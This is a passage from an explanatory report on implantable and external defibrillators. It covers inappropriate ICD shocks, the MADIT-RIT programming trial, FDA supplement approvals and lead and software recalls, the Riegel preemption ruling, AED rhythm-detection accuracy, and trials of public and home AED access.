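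Oversensing, in which the device counts signals that aren't heartbeats, came third. The device may count the electrical recovery after each beat (the T wave) as another beat and so measure double the true heart rate. It may also pick up signals from muscles, outside equipment or a damaged lead, the insulated wire that connects the implant to the heart. The engineers of the first ICD had designed its detector to do nothing if a broken wire sent no signal. But a cracked wire that makes and breaks contact as the heart moves sends spikes that can look like fibrillation. In one study of 1,570 inappropriate shocks, noise and oversensing accounted for 8.5 percent. Outside sources produced 57 percent of the noise episodes, and faulty leads or connectors produced 28 percent.

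Ip (2017), in *Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shock*, describes a 66-year-old woman who had both kinds of false alarm within moments. Her device first shocked her when a rhythm from above the lower chambers drove her heart at 240 beats a minute, a rate too fast for any sensible rate limit to have prevented the shock. Noise from a failing lead then set off several more shocks.

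Shocks hurt, and people who have had several report more anxiety and depression. According to *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*, adults who have had an inappropriate shock think more about having the device switched off than those who have had only appropriate ones. Each shock also drains the battery and brings the next operation closer. A few patients have far more inappropriate shocks than most. *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* describes one, and notes that only nine of 719 patients in MADIT II had more than five.

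Whether needless shocks also kill people is less clear. In MADIT II and another large trial, patients who had them died at about twice the rate of those who didn't. But atrial fibrillation causes needless shocks and also tends to accompany worse heart disease, so the disease could explain both the shocks and the deaths. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a comparison in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation went with a worse prognosis, while shocks from lead failure did not. If the shocks themselves caused the deaths, both kinds should have gone with a worse prognosis. A newer analysis of five trials, described in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, linked death only to a patient's first appropriate shock.

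Comparing patients who happened to get shocks with patients who didn't can't settle this. A fairer test would assign people at random to settings that produce more or fewer false alarms.

### A trial that changed only the settings

Arthur Moss, who had led the first MADIT trial, ran such a test with colleagues and presented the results in November 2012. The trial, MADIT-RIT, enrolled 1,500 patients who were getting an implant as a precaution and had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. About half received a device that also coordinates the beating of a failing heart. Boston Scientific, a manufacturer of ICDs, paid for the study. The three groups differed only in how doctors programmed the implant:

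| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Watch only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 and above | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The high-rate setting is based on the assumption that rhythms below 200 beats a minute rarely need treatment. The delayed setting makes the device wait before treating a fast rhythm, because many such rhythms are expected to stop by themselves.

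Both the high-rate and delayed settings reduced inappropriate therapy. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* reports a first inappropriate therapy in 21 percent of the conventional group, 4 percent of the high-rate group and 6 percent of the delayed group. Compared with conventional programming, the hazard ratio for inappropriate therapy was 0.21 with the high-rate setting (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 with the delayed setting (0.15 to 0.40).

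Patients also died less often. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.45 in the high-rate group (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 in the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02). The delayed group's result was not statistically significant by the usual standard, because its confidence interval includes 1.

A second summary, the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*, puts the shares with inappropriate therapy at 20, 4 and 5 percent and separates pacing from shocks:

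| Share of patients | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate therapy was pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| First inappropriate therapy was a shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| First appropriate therapy was pacing | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| First appropriate therapy was a shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Nearly all the treatment that the new settings avoided was pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that preventing inappropriate shocks saves lives, although its main result is easy to read that way.

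Appropriate therapy fell too, which may be the most informative result. Because the trial assigned patients at random, each group should have had about the same number of dangerous rhythms. Yet 22 percent of the conventional group had a first appropriate therapy, compared with 9 and 6 percent of the other two groups. Patients in those two groups did not faint or die more often, so many of the rhythms that the conventional setting appropriately treated would evidently have stopped without treatment. This is direct evidence against the old habit of counting each appropriate treatment as a life saved.

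The effect on deaths is less certain. The percentages correspond to about 34, 16 and 21 deaths over an average of 1.4 years, so a few more or fewer would have changed the result. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. If pacing itself were dangerous, patients who received only appropriate pacing should have died more often, but in a later analysis of the same trial their risk was no higher than that of other patients (hazard ratio 1.02). One American College of Cardiology summary calls the results "hypothesis generating", while another recommends that doctors adopt the new settings as soon as possible. The second position seems better, because the settings removed about three-quarters or more of the inappropriate therapy without any visible harm, and that would make them worth using even if they had no effect on deaths.

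The trial came 27 years after the FDA approved the first ICD. Doctors had set the devices to act quickly because they feared missing a fibrillation far more than giving a needless treatment. Approval had established that the machine could save lives, but not which threshold was best, and the conventional one triggered treatment too readily in these patients. The result doesn't necessarily apply to people who have already survived an arrhythmia, since the trial excluded them.

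### How an approved device turns into another one

A doctor can change an ICD's threshold during a clinic visit, but the manufacturer normally files a PMA supplement to change the device itself. In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted the supplements for every pacemaker, ICD and related implant from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, a median of 50 per original. If supplements that changed only manufacturing are excluded, each original application received about 2.6 a year and stayed in use for a median of 15 years, so a typical device went through nearly 40 such changes.

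Thirty-seven percent of the supplements changed the device's design. Rome and colleagues examined 64 of the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012 to see how often companies had tested changes in people. Supplements of this type often involve significant redesign. Only 15 of the 64, or 23 percent, included new clinical data.

The pace has not slowed. FDA's public *Total Product Life Cycle* database shows about 100 premarket approvals a year for standard ICDs from 2021 to 2025. Nearly all of these must be supplements, because few companies make the devices.

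Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, sorted the supplements for 373 high-risk devices of all kinds that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019:

| Type of supplement | Usual purpose | Number by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New uses and some major design changes | 132 |
| 180-day | Major design changes, labelling | 1,801 |
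| Real-time | Minor design changes | 1,239 |
| Special | Labelling changes that improve safety | 354 |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 7,250 |

Panel-track supplements, the only type that always requires clinical data, made up 1.2 percent of the total. Of the 1,635 supplements that changed a design or component, 61 percent went through the real-time route for minor changes.

There is a good case for this system. Two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing, such as a new way to sterilise a part, and a clinical trial of each would be absurd. Engineers can test many design changes adequately on a bench. Trials would also take years to detect the modest improvements most new versions bring. Suppose a better filter cut the share of patients with an inappropriate shock in six months from 8 percent to 5.5 percent. A randomised trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting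 that difference would need about 3,000 patients, twice as many as MADIT-RIT, and patients outside the trial would keep the worse filter until it finished. The FDA has since gone further for AI devices by letting makers agree a plan of future changes with it in advance.

The objection is that small changes add up. Regulators judge whether each supplement is an acceptable change from the previous version, so after 50 supplements the device may have little in common with the one that doctors tested in patients. Bench tests also cover only the failures that engineers think of.

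Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall and a 32 percent higher risk of the most serious class of recall. This doesn't prove that supplements cause recalls, because heavily used devices probably have more of both, and a company that discovers a fault may file a supplement to fix it. They also found that design was the leading cause of recalls, accounting for 56 of 193 overall and 23 of the 43 most serious. Software design caused 21 recalls, but only two of the most serious. The physical parts of high-risk devices have so far done more harm than their software, and the worst defibrillator cases fit that pattern.

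### Two thin leads

The lead is the most vulnerable part of an ICD. It bends with every heartbeat, about 37 million times a year, and carries both the faint signal the device reads and the shock it delivers. In the early 2000s, manufacturers tried to make leads thinner, because a thin lead is easier to thread through a vein and less likely to block it or interfere with a heart valve.

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a defibrillator lead 2.2 millimetres across. The FDA approved it without clinical data, through a 180-day supplement to a device from the mid-1990s. About 205,000 were implanted in the United States (Hauser, Sengupta and colleagues, 2019, *High shocking and pacing impedances due to defibrillation lead calcification*). The wires inside the lead broke too often. A broken wire could produce noise and a series of needless shocks, or fail to carry a shock the patient needed. Medtronic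 recalled the lead in 2007.

Regulators also approved St. Jude Medical's Riata lead without clinical data, through a real-time supplement, the route for minor changes. About 151,000 were implanted in American patients. The insulation failed, and the wires could work their way out through it. *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach* (Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happened in 19 to 28 percent of leads. Riata was recalled in 2011, and Dubin and colleagues link the two products to multiple deaths.

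A trial's chance of catching these faults would have depended on how quickly the leads failed. If one lead in 100 breaks each year, a one-year trial of 500 patients would produce about five broken leads, enough to prompt a closer look. A trial of 100 patients would have better than a one-in-three chance of showing none. A moderately large trial might well have exposed an early weakness. Instead, the evidence came from people who received the leads in ordinary care.

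A recalled lead is also risky to remove, because scar tissue grows around the wire and pulling it out can tear a vein or the heart. Many patients keep the lead, and their doctors monitor it for signs of trouble.

The manufacturers fixed the specific faults. St. Jude gave the Riata's successors a tougher coating, and wires emerged from fewer than 1 percent of them. But Tsurugi and colleagues describe a patient with a coated lead whose insulation had failed on the inside. The lead short-circuited, and the shock did not work.

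Medtronic tested its next thin lead, the OmniaSecure, in people before the FDA approved it in April 2025. The lead is about 1.6 millimetres across, and the trial included 675 patients at 45 hospitals. That November, Medtronic (2025) reported three years of results and predicted that 98.2 percent of the leads would be free of fractures after ten years. The prediction comes from a model, because nobody has had the lead for that long.

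### What Guidant knew

Another manufacturer, Guidant, sold an ICD, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, in which the insulation around a wire could break down. When the device tried to give a shock, the current short-circuited and wrecked the electronics, and the patient got no shock. Guidant learned of this in 2002 and changed the way it built new units, but it did not tell doctors and went on selling units it had made before the change.

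In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart disease, died on a cycling trip in Utah. His implant had short-circuited. His Minneapolis cardiologist, Barry Maron, and Maron's colleague Robert Hauser urged the manufacturer, Guidant, to warn other doctors, but the company refused. It wrote to them only in May, when *The New York Times* was about to publish the story.

Guidant's defence had some merit. The company knew of about two dozen failures among some 26,000 devices, and every operation to replace an implant carries a risk of infection and, rarely, death. If a warning led thousands of patients to have surgery, the operations might kill more of them than the fault would. But this is an argument only against replacing every device. Doctors also needed the information to decide whether to choose a different model for new patients, and whether to replace the implant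 in the few people most likely to need a shock. The true number of failures may also have been higher, since deaths from a failed ICD may go unreported.

The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, pleaded guilty in 2010 to filing a false report with the agency and failing to notify it promptly of a correction. In 2011 a court ordered Guidant to pay more than $296 million.

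### Why patients often cannot sue

Lawsuits are another way to hold a company responsible for a faulty product, but in 2008 the Supreme Court largely closed this route for devices with premarket approval (PMA). The case involved a balloon catheter with a PMA, not a defibrillator. Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a brief for law students, describes how the Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a heart procedure, and he and his wife sued.

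The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that a jury verdict under state law can amount to such a requirement. A jury that finds an approved design negligent is in effect demanding a different design from the one the FDA accepted, and the maker can't change that design without going back to the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims this can block, including negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling. Patients can still sue on the ground that the company broke the FDA's own rules, but they have to discover the violation first.

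Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion argued that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, while the FDA also weighs the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems, not to take away injured patients' right to compensation. The history partly supports both views. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* describes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device of the early 1970s that caused serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and many people concluded that the courts alone couldn't control dangerous devices. But California had begun to require its own approval of devices in 1970, which is the kind of state law Ginsburg believed Congress meant to block.

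Scalia's argument is strongest for a device that the FDA has reviewed using a clinical trial and much weaker for a change that nobody has tested in patients, yet the protection covers both. In 2009 a federal judge in Minnesota relied on *Riegel* to dismiss lawsuits over the Sprint Fidelis, although the FDA had approved the lead through a supplement, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Medtronic still paid to settle the claims. A device with only a 510(k) clearance gets much less protection, because the Supreme Court decided in 1996 that clearance mostly doesn't block such suits.

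### Recalls since 2022

The FDA's database lists 19 recalls of standard ICDs or their parts between January 2021 and November 2025, seven of them in the most serious class. Two of the seven concerned Medtronic's Cobalt and Crome models. Citeline's *Medtronic Recalls Cardiac Defibrillators Due To Reduced Shock Potential* reports that in the first, in 2022, a circuit meant to protect against shorts could cut a shock to 79 percent of its programmed energy. A software update fixed the fault. The second, in 2023, covered about 350,000 devices with a different electrical fault that could also weaken the shock. Becker's Hospital Review's *About 350K Medtronic defibrillators recalled* reports 28 complaints, 22 injuries and no deaths. Medtronic told doctors to reprogram the shock's path and not to replace the devices as a precaution.

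For the 2022 fault, Medtronic estimated the risk of death at 0.002 percent from leaving the device in and 0.032 to 0.043 percent from replacing it, which would make replacement at least 16 times as dangerous. Guidant had earlier argued that replacement was the greater risk, but Medtronic made the argument openly and gave figures.

Doctors also kept implanting new units of the recalled models. *Experts call for data transparency with recalled medical devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes objections from Daniel Kramer, one of the researchers who had counted the supplements, and Robert Hauser, who had pressed Guidant in 2005. They argued that the decision to keep implanting these models rested mainly on the manufacturer's analysis of its own data, which outsiders couldn't check, and that patients who had not yet received an implant could have a competitor's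 instead. They proposed that Medtronic share its full tracking and remote-monitoring data with an academic centre.

In 2019 Hauser and his colleagues searched the FDA's public incident reports for leads that had calcified, meaning a hard mineral layer had formed on the metal. They found 113, of which 109 were Boston Scientific's Endotak Reliance. Many of these leads had a coating on the shock coil that was supposed to keep tissue from growing into it. The mineral layer acts as an insulator. At a given voltage, if the resistance rises from 50 to 150 ohms, only a third of the current reaches the heart. Five of the leads failed to stop fibrillation when doctors tested them.

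Boston Scientific warned doctors in July 2025, more than five years later. By then, the company had reported 386 serious injuries and 16 deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Update on Alert*. As many as one life-saving shock in ten may fail when impedance is above 150 ohms. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ENDOTAK RELIANCE G/SG with 4SITE Connector* (2025) lists 247,702 leads in the United States and 344,670 abroad, made between 2002 and 2021.

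The delay was not entirely the fault of the company or the FDA. Hauser and colleagues couldn't calculate how common the fault was, because hospitals return only 4 to 10 percent of removed leads for analysis. The resistance may take eight years or more to start rising, so no realistic trial before approval would have revealed it. An ICD with this fault can correctly recognise fibrillation and decide to shock, but still fail to save the patient.

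The same year, a fault turned up in the detection software of Medtronic's Aurora EV-ICD, which the FDA approved in 2023. The device's lead lies under the breastbone instead of inside the heart. This makes the signal easier to confuse with other activity, so the software keeps adjusting how large a signal must be to count as a beat. According to Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), the device measures the height of each beat, then for about a third of a second ignores anything below 53 percent of that height, to avoid counting the T wave. It then lowers the threshold to 25 percent, and later lowers it further, so that it can detect the small waves of fibrillation.

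The fault arose if the device finished charging for a shock within 129 milliseconds of a beat, while it was still measuring. The measurement stopped early, and the detection threshold stayed at 53 percent. If the following waves were much smaller, the device could not detect them, and the shock was delayed until a large enough wave occurred. At 200 beats a minute, charging would end within that window about 43 percent of the time, so the first condition was common, but the sudden drop in wave height was rare.

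By October 2025 Medtronic knew of six delays of 2 to 17 seconds among about 4,900 implants, and of no deaths or lasting harm. That is 0.12 percent of devices, but the figure understates the risk to someone in fibrillation, because most of those patients had probably never needed a shock. Five of the six delays were found when doctors induced an arrhythmia to test the implant. The fault affected only shocks that the device can still cancel after charging, so a feature designed to prevent needless shocks had introduced a risk of delay. An update during a clinic visit corrects the fault, and Medtronic wanted every patient to have it within three to six months.

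The same kind of software has also reduced inappropriate shocks. Medtronic reported that 5.5 percent of 786 patients with the commercial Aurora had one in the first six months, compared with 8.1 percent in the pre-approval trial. The two groups were not randomised, so differences between the patients may account for some of the gap. *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* describes a filter with the same purpose that Boston Scientific added to its own under-the-skin model, approved in 2016.

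Quick software fixes can also go wrong. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Safety Alerts*, Boston Scientific warned doctors in September 2025 about unintended behaviour in new software for its Accolade pacemakers, and in March 2026 it asked them to install another version. The FDA's list of serious recalls and early alerts included no implantable defibrillators between 1 January and 23 September 2026.

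The FDA continued to receive reports of individual incidents, including more than 15,000 for standard ICDs in the part of 2026 that its database covers. Since 2021 the most commonly reported problem has been oversensing, with 34,680 reports. Undersensing, in which the device misses real beats, had 6,190, and failure to deliver a shock or pacing had 878. The real gap is probably smaller, because missed emergencies are less likely to be reported.

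## External defibrillators for untrained users

A cardiologist chooses an ICD's settings for one patient. An AED may hang on a wall for years and then have to work on whoever has collapsed nearby, used by someone who may never have used one before. Nobody can adjust it to the patient. FDA scientists Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010) explain in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* that most models have a single sensitivity and specificity, which the manufacturer sets.

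### From pads to shock

The user turns on the unit and follows its spoken instructions to stick two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal. An algorithm, or mathematical process for interpreting information (Philips, 2017), then determines whether the patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock.

Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator* reproduces the FDA's safety summary for one model, which is meant for ambulance crews and other trained responders. If the FR3 detects a heart rhythm that needs a shock, it stores energy in a capacitor and an orange button starts to flash. Pressing the button sends 150 joules through the chest, or 50 if the user has inserted a key for small children. The unit also gives instructions for CPR, the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep some blood moving. A conventional AED analyses the rhythm again every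 two minutes, and the user has to stop compressions during each analysis.

The algorithm classifies only the heart rhythm. The user decides whether the patient needs an AED, and the FR3's label restricts its use to people who are unconscious, are not breathing normally and have no pulse. Because of this selection, rhythms that need a shock are common among the patients the algorithm assesses. In a hospital study that Krauthamer and colleagues cite, 23 percent of adults in apparent cardiac arrest had one. At that rate, an AED with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would be right in 96.4 percent of its shocks and 97.1 percent of its decisions not to shock.

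A semi-automatic AED advises a shock and a person presses the button, while a fully automatic one gives the shock by itself. ZOLL makes its AED Plus in both forms, and FDA records show that the agency approved the two versions under a single application.

Even a semi-automatic AED, which delivers a shock only when someone presses a button, makes the medical judgement alone. The person pressing the button can make sure that nobody is touching the patient, because the shock can injure a bystander, but they can't check the machine's reading of the rhythm. Most bystanders couldn't read a heart tracing, and one version of the FR3, an AED, doesn't display it. When the FDA wrote that AEDs "diagnose", one commenter objected that they merely sense shockable rhythms. The agency disagreed in the Federal Register, though its regulation uses the words "analyzes" and "interprets".

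### Why the accuracy goals differ by rhythm

In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA), a charity that writes resuscitation guidelines, published accuracy goals for these algorithms. The table shows these goals beside the FR3's results. Coarse fibrillation has large waves, and asystole is a flat line, meaning the heart has no electrical activity.

| Rhythm | AHA goal | Fewest recordings allowed | FR3 recordings | FR3 correct |
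|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock in more than 90% | 200 | 300 | 98.7% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock in more than 75% | 50 | 100 | 78% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock in more than 99% | 100 | 300 | 100% |
| Other organised rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock in more than 95% | 30 | 450 | 100% |
| Asystole | No shock in more than 95% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

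Krauthamer and colleagues explain that the goals differ because the risk and benefit of a shock differ for each rhythm. A person with a normal rhythm may only have fainted, and a shock can't help and might stop a working heart, so the goal is strictest there. In asystole a shock is also useless, but the heart has already stopped, and the main harm is time lost from chest compressions. Coarse fibrillation kills unless a shock ends it, so the AHA allows few misses. The goal for rapid ventricular tachycardia is looser, probably because some people with that rhythm still have a pulse and it is harder to distinguish from fast rhythms that a shock won't help.

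The goals are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones, although a missed fibrillation is far more likely to kill. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms*, published in 2022, defends this priority by arguing that a mistaken shock could itself cause a cardiac arrest. Another reason to accept it is that a shock can't be undone, whereas an AED that misses fibrillation can check again two minutes later, though the patient's odds worsen in the meantime.

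*Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, a 2026 paper on software that filters out interference from chest compressions, still uses the goals as its thresholds. Nobody has set goals for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of children in cardiac arrest, had to use the general ones. The FR3's evidence for children included a follow-up of earlier Philips models with 23 cases that researchers could analyse. Shocks ended fibrillation in all seven children who had it, and the AED correctly gave no shock to the other 16.

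### Testing on recorded rhythms

Manufacturers test against these goals with rhythm libraries, which are collections of heart recordings labelled by experts. They run the algorithm on each recording and compare its decision with the label. *A new rhythm library for testing automatic external defibrillators* (Cummins, 1988) describes an early library, built from tapes of real cardiac arrests in Iowa and the Seattle area. It had 102 stretches of fibrillation, each at least six seconds long, and 144 of other rhythms. Three AEDs of the time classified 88 to 93 percent of the fibrillation stretches as needing a shock, along with 5 to 10 percent of the others, though some of those other rhythms were so fast that a shock may have been right.

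Testing on a library of recordings allows devices to be compared on identical cases without risk to patients, but the scores tend to overstate how well a device performs. The AHA's method requires three experts to agree on each label, which removes many of the hardest recordings. The FR3's file reports some of these borderline rhythms separately, and the algorithm did much worse on them. It advised a shock in only 52 of 97 recordings of weak or slow fibrillation for which at least two of the three physicians would have advised one. It did so in 13 of 55 for less clear-cut ventricular tachycardia, a group in which the physicians had disagreed about 71 percent of the recordings. The AHA sets no performance goal for either type of rhythm.

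The recordings for the AHA tests are also free of interference, while a real patient may be in a moving ambulance or have someone touching them. Some recordings may come from the same patient. Krauthamer and colleagues warn that recordings from one patient tend to resemble each other, so a set of 300 may contain less information than one recording from each of 300 patients.

Even if every recording is independent, a perfect score proves less than it appears to. The FR3 advised no shocks in 300 normal recordings. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *e*)^300. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5 percent of the time is

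*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

We can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the FR3 would wrongly shock fewer than about one normal heart in 100. That just meets the AHA's goal of 99 percent, and 299 recordings is the fewest that could do so at this level of confidence. (The FDA's summary gives a slightly better limit, 99.2 percent, because the AHA asks for only 90 percent confidence.)

The AHA's minimum of 100 normal recordings is too few to show that a device meets the AHA's goal. A device that wrongly shocks one normal heart in 100 would have a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes on that many recordings. The AHA in effect accepts this, since it requires a lower confidence limit of only 97 percent. It makes a similar allowance for rapid ventricular tachycardia. The FR3 passed with 78 percent, although its lower confidence limit was 71.7 percent, below the 75 percent goal.

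### What happened in real cardiac arrests

In *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), MacDonald and colleagues compared how AEDs performed in the field with the American Heart Association's goals. They downloaded the memory of every AED that Boston's emergency services had used in a cardiac arrest from 1995 to 1997. A paramedic and a physician independently read each of the 3,448 rhythms and checked whether the patient had received the right treatment.

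Specificity was 99.9 percent, with two needless shocks. But sensitivity was 81.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 77.9 to 83.8). In 130 cases, a patient who needed a shock didn't get one. The researchers attributed 55 of these misses to the AED and 70 to the operator, and could not classify five. Sadovsky (2002) reports in *Efficacy of Automated External Defibrillators Out of Hospital* that most errors happened because someone moved the patient during the analysis, by giving compressions or breaths, or stopped the analysis too soon.

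Judging by the published percentages, about 684 rhythms needed a shock. If the AED's own 55 errors had been the only ones, sensitivity would have been 92 percent, close to the three devices' scores on Cummins's library. Sensitivity was therefore lower in the field largely because of the operators, who were firefighters and ambulance crews trained to use the machine. The researchers suggested a prompt to tell operators when the AED was analysing, and a lockout to stop them interrupting it.

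Later field results are better. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 3,310 analyses by AEDs used between 2012 and 2014. The AEDs advised a shock in 99 percent of coarse fibrillation and advised none in 98 percent of the rhythms that didn't need one. When human errors are counted, 94 percent of the rhythms that needed a shock got one, compared with 81 percent in Boston, though the patients and the mix of rhythms may have differed. Forty-four of the 1,091 shock recommendations were wrong, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm.

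In 59 cases in the same study, the AED advised a shock but the patient didn't get it. The operator failed to deliver the shock in 33 of these, someone removed the AED in 17, and the operator switched it off in eight. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of the errors they found, which seems too optimistic. Of the 129 errors, only the 33 undelivered shocks, about a quarter, are clearly ones that removing the shock button would fix. An automatic unit can't stop people from moving the patient during the analysis. It would also give operators no chance to withhold a mistaken shock, although few would know when to do so.

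Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, tested an algorithm that reads the heart rhythm during chest compressions to catch fibrillation that returns soon after a shock. If it detects a rhythm that needs a shock, the rescuer can stop after about a minute instead of two. Otherwise compressions continue until the usual two-minute check. Compressions distort the signal, and the algorithm misclassified 13.5 percent of flat lines as needing a shock while they continued. A detection during compressions therefore only prompts the rescuer to pause, and the algorithm then checks the clean signal for five seconds before advising a shock. With both steps, it correctly advised against a shock for all 535 flat lines and for 927 of 930 organised rhythms. It missed 35 of 409 fibrillations, or 9 percent, most of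 them in the first step.

The Paris fire brigade's AEDs had an overall sensitivity of 94.9 percent in that study. This figure is probably a little high, because the study enrolled only patients whose first AED analysis had advised a shock. Some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Schiller. The study also shows why a small error rate on normal rhythms does limited harm in practice, because only 16 of its 3,144 analyses involved a normal rhythm.

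| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Three AEDs on Cummins's library, 1988 | 88–93% | 90–95% |
| Boston, 1995–1997 (shock given) | 81.0% | 99.9% |
| Zijlstra and colleagues, 2012–2014 (shock advised) | 99% for coarse fibrillation | 98% |
| Paris, 2021–2022 (shock advised) | 94.9% | 99.3–100%, depending on the rhythm |

AEDs still make mistakes on unusual heart rhythms that a test library might not contain. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose upper heart chambers were quivering while the lower ones beat only slowly. The AED at first correctly advised no shock. Then the slow beats paused, leaving only the quivering on the trace, and the AED shocked him.

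A good score on recordings also doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit. Philips developed an algorithm to decide whether a patient in fibrillation should get a shock at once or a period of CPR first. On past cases from Rochester, Minnesota, it would have given immediate shocks to 94 percent of the patients who survived with their brain function intact, and CPR first to 48 percent of those who died. But using the algorithm didn't improve survival in a randomised trial in London and New York, with 987 patients in the analysis.

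### Whether access saved lives

An AED's accuracy matters only if someone fetches the device in time. Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004), in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this in the Public Access Defibrillation trial. From 2000 to 2003 they recruited more than 19,000 volunteers in 993 "community units" in the United States and Canada, mostly single buildings such as shopping centres and apartment complexes. They randomly assigned units rather than individual patients because a person in cardiac arrest cannot consent to joining a trial. Volunteers in half the units learned CPR alone, and those in the other half also learned to use an AED.

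The researchers counted survivors instead of calculating survival rates. Volunteers with an AED might report more arrests, and an AED's recording makes an arrest easier to confirm. Either would have distorted the number of arrests, and therefore the survival rate.

In the AED units, 30 people survived to leave hospital out of 128 confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 15 out of 107 in the CPR-only units. The AED units had twice as many survivors, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 1.07 to 3.77. They also had more volunteers, who responded to a larger share of arrests, which could explain part of the benefit. But bystanders gave CPR about equally often in both groups, so the AEDs themselves probably accounted for most of it. The trial recorded no inappropriate shocks.

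The volunteers had trained and retrained, so the trial provides little evidence about complete beginners. *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator*, a 2020 simulation study by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, found that most untrained people couldn't use an AED effectively. When the researchers retested participants after three months, only 26 percent of those aged 55 to 65 managed to deliver a shock, compared with 64 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Even AEDs for public places may have labels written for trained users, as the AED Plus does.

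Public AEDs also can't reach most patients. Hallstrom and colleagues note that about 80 percent of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home, and residential buildings in their trial had only two survivors, one in each group. They estimated that public AED programmes across the country might save 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. But the trial's 1,600 AEDs, in place for an average of 21.5 months, produced only 15 extra survivors, or one for about every 190 years of AED service.

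The next step was to put AEDs in the homes of people at high risk. Bardy, Lee and colleagues published the results of the Home AED trial in 2008 in *Home use of automated external defibrillators for sudden cardiac arrest*. The trial enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart but did not qualify for an ICD. Bardy reports that it ran at 178 clinics in seven countries. According to NEJM Clinician, someone in each control-group household learned to call an ambulance promptly and then give CPR, while in the other group someone learned to use an AED first.

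Home AEDs made no detectable difference in mortality. After a median of 37 months, 228 of 3,506 people (6.5 percent) had died in the control group and 222 of 3,495 (6.4 percent) in the AED group. The hazard ratio was 0.97 (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.17).

The AED's algorithm doesn't seem to be the reason. *Automated External Defibrillators and CPR Are Equally Helpful for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (2008), a statement from NHLBI, the US government institute that funded the trial, says that the devices worked for certain kinds of arrest but that families underused them. Only 160 of the 450 deaths came from a sudden arrest with a fast rhythm, the kind an AED can treat. A home AED also doesn't help a patient who collapses alone or asleep. Rhythms at home may also be less treatable. Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM*, a news report on a later study, says that shockable rhythms are more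 common in public places, and that their share of all arrests outside hospital has fallen from 70 to 23 percent in 30 years.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. If home AEDs had prevented a quarter of the control group's roughly 80 treatable deaths, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.91, well within the confidence interval. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile for some families but a poor return on thousands of machines.

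### Failure reports and a push for stricter review

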